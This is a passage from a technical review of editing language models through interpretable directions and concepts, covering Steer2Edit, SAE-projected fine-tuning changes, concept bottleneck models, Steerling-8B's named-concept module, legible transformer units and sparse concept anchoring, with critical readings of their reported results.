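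Models that rescale a block's output before adding it to the stream, as Gemma does, are a subtler exception. If the MLP's output is y and the edit adds c·u, the model rescales y + c·u to a fixed length, so a large c also shrinks the rest of the MLP's contribution to the stream. Steering the stream directly would leave that contribution unchanged.

When an edit covers two layers, the change at the first layer alters the activations that set the strength of the change at the second. The formula still holds at each layer if h comes from the edited model. Recording the strengths in the original model and replaying them as steering would therefore give a somewhat different result.

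A rank-one weight edit can't reproduce every kind of steering. Clamping a feature adds (α − zⱼ)·dⱼ to the stream, and the SAE computes zⱼ as a nonlinear function of the whole stream. A rank-one change to an MLP's output matrix adds a fixed direction, scaled only by a weighted sum of that MLP's neuron activations. Ablating a direction from the stream removes what every earlier layer wrote along it, while Astra's trial with α = 1 removed only what two MLPs wrote.

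### Turning directions into lasting weight edits

A steering vector supplies u, but a weight edit also needs a v, and someone has to decide which parts of the model to change. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, derive all of these from a steering vector s without any training. They treat each attention head's output matrix and each MLP neuron's output vector as a separate component Wᵢ, and give it the change

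ΔWᵢ = λᵢ·ŝ k̂ᵢᵀ

where ŝ is s scaled to length 1. They require the edit to change nothing perpendicular to s, which forces its output direction to be ŝ. They choose k̂ᵢ so that the edit is strongest on the inputs where the component already writes most along s, and prove that the best choice points along Wᵢᵀs. Astra's v has the same form, because −α(u·wⱼ) is −α times the corresponding entry of Wᵀu.

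The strength λᵢ depends on the component's average behaviour. If μᵢ is its average input, then

gᵢ = cos(s, Wᵢμᵢ)

measures whether the component usually writes along s or against it. Sun and colleagues then maximise the total agreement between the strengths and these scores, with penalties for editing many components and for large edits. The solution is

λᵢ = sign(gᵢ) · max(|gᵢ| − t, 0) / c

where the constants t and c come from the penalties. With t = 0.1 and c = 0.4, a component with a score of 0.3 gets a strength of 0.5, and one with a score of 0.05 stays as it was. The edit reinforces components that usually write along s and suppresses those that oppose it.

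The formulas simplify for a single neuron because its input is one number. The edit adds a fixed amount of ŝ to the neuron's output vector, with the sign that moves its average contribution towards s. Across many neurons, this replaces the single steering vector with many small additions along ŝ, each scaled by its neuron's activation.

At equal performance on other tasks, Sun and colleagues' method beat the best steering method they compared by 17.2% on safety, 9.8% on truthfulness and 12.2% on shortening a model's reasoning. This supports their argument that ordinary steering does unnecessary harm by pushing on every token and treating all components alike. But their vector s is a difference in means, and anything it contains besides the intended behaviour also goes into the weights.

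SALVE, a 2025 method for image models, starts from SAE features instead of a difference in means. It uses a feature to guide a weight edit that permanently strengthens or weakens that feature.

### Filtering a weight change through SAE features

SALVE and Steer2Edit both build a weight change from a concept's direction. Another approach is to start with the weight change from fine-tuning and keep only the part that lies along relevant SAE features. Lei, Ciobanu and colleagues (2026) tried this with Gemma 3 4B in *Interpretability-Guided Layer Selection over Subspace Projection*. They fine-tuned the model on 3,865 number theory problems, subtracted the old weights from the new ones, and projected the difference onto the directions of features that were more active on number theory than on other subjects.

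The projection kept at most 3.5% of the change, measured by the size of the weight matrices. An SAE with 16 times as many features did not solve the problem. The table shows accuracy on number theory when the researchers added different versions of the change to the original model.

| Change added to the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 29.6% |
| The full change, in all 34 layers | 30.0% |
| The projected change, in selected layers | 33.9% |
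| The full change, in 14 selected layers | 39.4% |

Lei and colleagues attribute the loss to a mismatch between SAE directions, which describe the activations a model produces, and weight changes, which alter how the model computes them. This explanation has some merit, because a feature's direction can indicate where an edit should write but not which inputs should trigger it.

The size of the loss is weaker evidence for the mismatch than it seems. The best projected version had rank 3, so it presumably kept three directions. Gemma's residual stream has 2,560 dimensions, and three random directions would keep about √(3/2560), or 3.4%, of a change spread evenly over them. Nearly all of the reported loss could therefore come from keeping so few directions. In that case, the chosen features captured no more of the fine-tuning than random directions would, which is a poor result for an interpretable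 filter. But SAE directions can still be useful for editing weights, since PISCES used them successfully to rewrite neurons' output vectors and remove whole subjects.

The projected change also raised the number theory score by 4.3 points, but the gain was not statistically significant. Even a gain of this size would be surprising if it were real, because so little of the original change remained.

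The researchers recommend using the SAE only to choose layers, then adding the unfiltered change to those layers. They score each layer by the largest ratio of a feature's average activation on number theory to its average activation on other subjects, and select the layers that score at least 4. This significantly improved performance on five of seven mathematical subjects and made none significantly worse. But when they raised the cut-off to 4.5, which dropped three layers, performance didn't improve significantly on any of the seven.

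## Models trained with named concepts inside

Every edit described so far starts with a trained model, so the editor has to find a concept before changing it. A developer can instead choose the concepts in advance and train the model to compute its answers through them. The editor then knows where each concept should be, though the model may still store some information about it elsewhere.

### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

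Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced the concept bottleneck model in 2020. It computes an answer in two steps:

x → c → y

One part of the network maps the input x to a list c of named concept values, and another part computes the answer y from c alone. A model that grades arthritis from knee X-rays might first estimate how narrow the joint space is and whether there are bone spurs. If a radiologist notices that the model missed a bone spur, they can enter the right value, and the model recomputes the grade. Training needs concept labels as well as answers, because one loss compares the predicted concepts with their labels and another compares the predicted answer with the true one.

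Such corrections work only if a concept value represents the concept it is named for. When both losses train the whole network together, the values can pick up extra information that helps to predict the answer, a problem called leakage. Suppose a classifier has to tell crows from blackbirds, and one of its concepts is "black wings", which both birds have. It could learn to give crows a value of 0.95 and blackbirds 0.8. Both values mean "yes", so the concept loss barely changes, but the final step can now separate the species. Correcting a blackbird's value from 0.8 to 1 would then make the classifier label it a crow, even though the bird does have black wings. Koh and colleagues remedy this by training the final step on the true concept labels, so that it never learns to use such differences.

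Developers can also add a bottleneck to a model that is already trained. In the post-hoc version that Mert Yuksekgonul and colleagues proposed in 2022, developers find a direction for each concept in the model's activations and train a simple classifier on the readings along these directions. This requires labelled examples of each concept but no concept labels for the main training set. However, the original model was not trained to keep the concepts separate, so other content may again leak into a reading. If the readings leave out too much information, developers can add a second predictor that uses the full activation, but its contribution to the answer bypasses the named concepts.

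### Steerling-8B's concepts

A language model needs far more concepts than a bird classifier, and no list covers everything in a text. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that the company Guide Labs trained with 33,732 named concepts and a separate channel for everything else.

To build the list of concepts, the researchers had a language model tag 44 million short passages from web pages, papers, mathematics and code. They grouped and merged the 14 million different tags into concepts with names and descriptions, and a smaller model then labelled all 11 billion passages of the training text. To check the names, they showed people the words that are unusually common in passages with a given concept and asked them to rate possible names from 1 to 5. The raters didn't know where each name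 came from. The list's names averaged 3.98, names written by other people 3.50, and names of similar concepts 2.72. This is good evidence for the naming method, but the test covered only 34 concepts.

The concept module sits between the last transformer layer and the layer that computes the token scores. It splits the final vector h into three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε,  k̂ = Σ kᵢKᵢ,  û = Σ uⱼUⱼ

Kᵢ is the learned vector for named concept i, and kᵢ is its activation, a number between 0 and 1 that a small network computes from h. The unnamed channel û works the same way with 101,196 vectors that the model learns without labels. The remainder ε is whatever the two channels don't capture. In the final version, only the 32 most active named concepts and the 128 most active unnamed ones contribute at each token.

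The labels say that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage, but not at which token. Training therefore computes the probability that at least one token t shows the concept,

k_passage = 1 − Πₜ (1 − kₜ)

and compares it with the label. Another loss trains û to reconstruct what the correct named concepts leave of h. To keep the two channels apart, an independence loss penalises the covariance between them:

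L_indep = ‖ΨᵀΦ‖² / (d²(M − 1))

The rows of Φ and Ψ hold k̂ and û for M tokens, with their averages subtracted, and d is the length of h. The loss is zero when no number in one channel correlates with any number in the other.

### What each concept adds to a score

The score ℓ_y of a token y is the dot product of h with the token's output vector W_y, so it splits in the same way:

ℓ_y = Σ kᵢ(Kᵢ·W_y) + Σ uⱼ(Uⱼ·W_y) + ε·W_y

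A named concept's contribution to a token's score is the concept's activation multiplied by Kᵢ·W_y, so anyone can compute it without running the model again. Suppose "baseball" has an activation of 0.8, and Kᵢ·W_y is 2.5 for the token "pitcher" and −0.5 for "banana". The concept adds 2.0 to the score of "pitcher" and subtracts 0.4 from the score of "banana". Setting the activation to zero, with everything else fixed, lowers the score of "pitcher" by exactly 2.0 and raises the score of "banana" by 0.4. Raising the activation from 0.8 to 1 increases the score of "pitcher" by 0.5 and lowers the score of "banana" by 0.1.

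The rise in "banana" is a real side effect. When Madsen and colleagues subtracted a concept for academic publishing, unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. Their method of suppression therefore lowers only the tokens that the concept promotes:

ℓ_y → ℓ_y − s·max(0, e·W_y)

where e is the concept's vector scaled to length 1 and s is the strength. They combine this with a push away from the concept in earlier layers. The penalty on the scores doesn't depend on whether the concept is active, so it works like a list of discouraged words and affects text on any subject.

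### How far the exactness reaches

Madsen and colleagues call this decomposition exact, which is true for the scores of a single token. It is exact because ε is defined as h minus the other two parts, so the three parts always add up to h. Random vectors with random names would give an equally exact decomposition. Its value depends on how much of each score the named concepts explain and whether their content is also stored elsewhere.

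The researchers measured the two channels' contribution to the scores at 87.6% after the main training, with the rest coming from ε. This figure combines named and unnamed concepts, so it would be just as high if nearly all of the contribution came from the unnamed channel. Removing ε raises the share to 100% by definition, but in a smaller test model it also lowered HellaSwag accuracy from about 36% to 31%.

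The named concepts also overlap. Madsen and colleagues write that the module avoids superposition because each concept has its own vector, but 33,732 vectors can't all be perpendicular in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Removing "baseball" can therefore leave part of its direction in place, because the vector for "softball" overlaps with it.

It is harder to rule out that the unnamed channel still carries named concepts. The independence loss penalises only linear relationships, so a nonlinear classifier could still detect a named concept in û. LEACE has the same limitation. The loss also remained above zero, at 1.55 after the main training and 2.86 after instruction tuning. The increase means more overlap, although the scale makes it hard to say how much. Training a classifier to find "baseball" in û and ε alone would be a more direct test.

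The formula also covers only one step of generation. Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model that starts with a block of 64 blank tokens and fills them in one at a time, beginning with the one it is most confident about. Once an edit changes a token, the model computes every remaining token from different text, including any that come earlier in the block.

To amplify a concept, the researchers add its vector to the activations at every layer from a chosen point onward, rather than changing kᵢ in the module. The later layers respond to the vector before the module computes anything, so the result is as hard to predict as that of any other steering vector.

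### Steering towards 72 concepts

Madsen and colleagues tested amplification on 72 randomly chosen concepts. The model continued a fixed prompt for 128 tokens, and a judge model rated the text from 0 to 2 for the concept and from 0 to 2 for quality. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two average ratings. To test prompting, they put the concept's name and description before the prompt.

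| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining, no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| After pretraining, prompting | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| After pretraining, steering | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| After further training, steering | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

After pretraining, steering brought out the concepts more strongly than prompting did but produced much worse text. About a third of the concepts never became active at any strength, even though the model was built around their vectors. Madsen and colleagues explain that nobody had added these vectors to the activations during training, so the model could not respond to them. Evidently, a model can use a direction to produce a concept even when its earlier layers cannot respond to that direction.

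They then trained the model on another 150 billion tokens. In four short phases near the start, they added a concept's vector at tokens that express the concept, and trained the model to activate the concept and predict words typical of it. In a smaller experiment with 10 billion tokens, the concept rating rose to 1.21 and the quality rating to 0.99 without these phases. With them, the ratings were 1.24 and 1.14, and scores on general tests hardly changed. The phases therefore mainly improved the quality of steered text, while ordinary training accounted for most of the increase in the concept rating. The combined score with the phases was 1.19, slightly higher than the final model's 1.15. This may be because the data differed, but the long ordinary training after the steering phases may also have reduced their benefit.

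Prompting still scores marginally higher than the final model's steering, even though the prompting score comes from the less trained version. The combined scores are also generous. Taking the harmonic mean for each answer before averaging, as AxBench does, lowers the final model's score to 0.96. Like AxBench, this test doesn't measure the model's other abilities.

### The cost in general ability

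Steerling averages 51.6% on seven standard tests. Six open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute, average 57.8%, so Steerling is about 11% behind in relative terms. It beats the older LLaMA 2 7B (48.2%) and DeepSeek 7B (49.3%) but trails OLMo 2 7B (67.3%) by almost 16 points. The gap is wider after instruction tuning, when Steerling averages 33.6% on six tests and five tuned peers average 45.4%.

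Factors other than the concepts may contribute to these gaps. Steerling also differs from most of its peers in using diffusion, its pretraining text contained little mathematics and code, and Madsen and colleagues found that they had masked too many tokens late in pretraining. Their better evidence comes from smaller models that they trained with and without the concept module, in both diffusion and ordinary left-to-right versions. They conclude that the module reduces performance slightly and that the reduction doesn't grow with scale.

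In these pairs, the loss fell a little faster with compute in the models that had the module. The researchers attribute this to the module handicapping the smallest models, where it makes up 89% of the parameters, compared with 4% in Steerling. A handicap that shrinks with size is plausible and supports their main claim. But the largest of these runs used less than half a percent of Steerling's compute, and there is no matching model without the module at Steerling's size.

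All four interpretability measures also improved with compute: how well the module detects concepts, how separate the two channels are, how much of the scores they account for, and how well the words a concept promotes match its name. For the match with names, extrapolation from the small models predicted a rating of 3.87 out of 5 for Steerling, and the actual rating was 3.77. The predicted share of the scores was 91.5%, and the actual share was 87.6%.

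Making a model's structure readable can reduce its performance much more than this. Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025), in *TopK Language Models*, trained models in which all but the last two layers keep only their 64 largest activations, so that the neurons resemble SAE features. In their largest model, accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, fell from 64.1% to 32.6%, not far above guessing, although they describe the loss in performance as small.

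### Transformers with readable units

Labelling a trillion tokens is a lot of work, and it limits the model to concepts that someone thought of naming. Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, makes units readable without any labels. In a transformer with 125 million parameters, he replaced most of each MLP neuron's usual computation with a combination of two detectors:

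A = σ(W_a x),  B = σ(W_b x)

A·B and A·(1 − B)

The function σ keeps each detector's output between 0 and 1, so one kind of unit represents "A and B" and the other represents "A but not B". Training determines what A and B detect.

A detector is easiest to read if its value v is nearly always close to 0 or 1, so Oskin penalised the average of v(1 − v). This almost ruined the model. With μ for the detector's average and var for its variance,

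average of v(1 − v) = μ(1 − μ) − var

This is zero for a useful detector that switches cleanly between 0 and 1, but also for one that is stuck at 1. Many detectors got stuck, and only 2% were still both decisive and responsive to the input. Oskin then penalised detectors whose variance was too low and let each unit learn how much ordinary neuron behaviour to mix in, after which the share rose to 78%. For about a third of the units, neither of his two decoding methods could turn the unit's output into a recognisable category of words, so a unit that switches cleanly may not represent a concept that people can name.

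Oskin added a multiple of a word's embedding to a unit's output vector, both in this model and in an ordinary transformer of the same size. He set the strength so that the edit promoted the word equally in both models where the unit was active, then measured how much the next-token probabilities changed where it was inactive. These side effects differed little between the models in the first three layers. With the readable units, they were 184 times smaller in layers 6 to 8 and 52 times smaller in layers 9 to 11.

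The ratios are so large partly because they depend on the edit's effect where the unit is inactive. That effect scales with the unit's activation, so it is zero for a unit that switches off completely. Ordinary neurons usually keep a small activation, so editing them still has some effect. When Oskin measured the change over all positions, the readable units were only 1.4 times better. The advantage also has little to do with meaning. Units that switched off more completely had smaller side effects, but units whose output had a recognisable name tended to have larger ones.

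The design also makes it easy to set a unit to respond only when two concepts appear together. In one unit, Oskin set A to detect "king" and B to detect "France", and the unit was then active only on texts that mentioned both. He argues that an ordinary neuron cannot do this, but one with a suitable threshold can come close. If each concept contributes 1 and the threshold is 1.5, only the two together exceed it.

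Promoting a word is different from adding its concept. To make the model continue as if France had already come up, Oskin had to add a difference in means at a middle layer. This reduced the divergence between the model's next-token probabilities and those after a real mention of France from 0.77 to 0.45. Adding the embedding of "France" late in the network increased the divergence to at least 13. He trained each version of the model only once, so differences between versions could be partly due to chance.

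### Reserving a place for one concept

If only a few concepts are dangerous enough to remove, a developer may not need to make the whole model readable. *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (2025) proposes fixing the positions of those few concepts during training and leaving the rest unconstrained. The experiments use a small network that compresses colours into four or five numbers and reconstructs them. The numbers form a vector of length 1, and an extra loss pulls examples labelled "red" towards the direction (1, 0, 0, 0). About 83 labelled examples among 96,064 were enough, even though some labels were deliberately wrong.

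*Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*, a later post about the same work, describes two ways of removing red. One ablates the red direction while the network runs. If a colour has a cosine of c with red, this removes a component of length c, so the squared error should grow in proportion to c². The measurements fit this prediction closely (R² = 0.99). Red came out as roughly medium grey and orange became somewhat less accurate, while lime, purple and cyan were unaffected.

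Permanent removal was harder because deleting the weights that read and write the red dimension also damaged cyan. Training had not kept other colours out of that dimension. The researchers therefore added a fifth number and losses that pushed all colours away from the red dimension early in training. Later, the pull on labelled examples outweighed these losses and moved red into the cleared space. Deleting the weights then removed red without measurable damage to cyan, and the error for red was 0.34, close to the 1/3 that the geometry predicts.

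The side effects of this edit could be predicted more accurately than those of any other edit to a trained network described here. But the network is tiny, and its task is little more than geometry. The post lists as open questions whether, in a transformer, attention could bring the concept back from other tokens and whether the residual stream could carry it past the edited layer. Even if an edit's side effects are perfectly predictable, it may still affect more than its target. It seems right that removing red should also affect orange, but if the target were dangerous biology, the same gradual falloff would weaken closely related ordinary biology.
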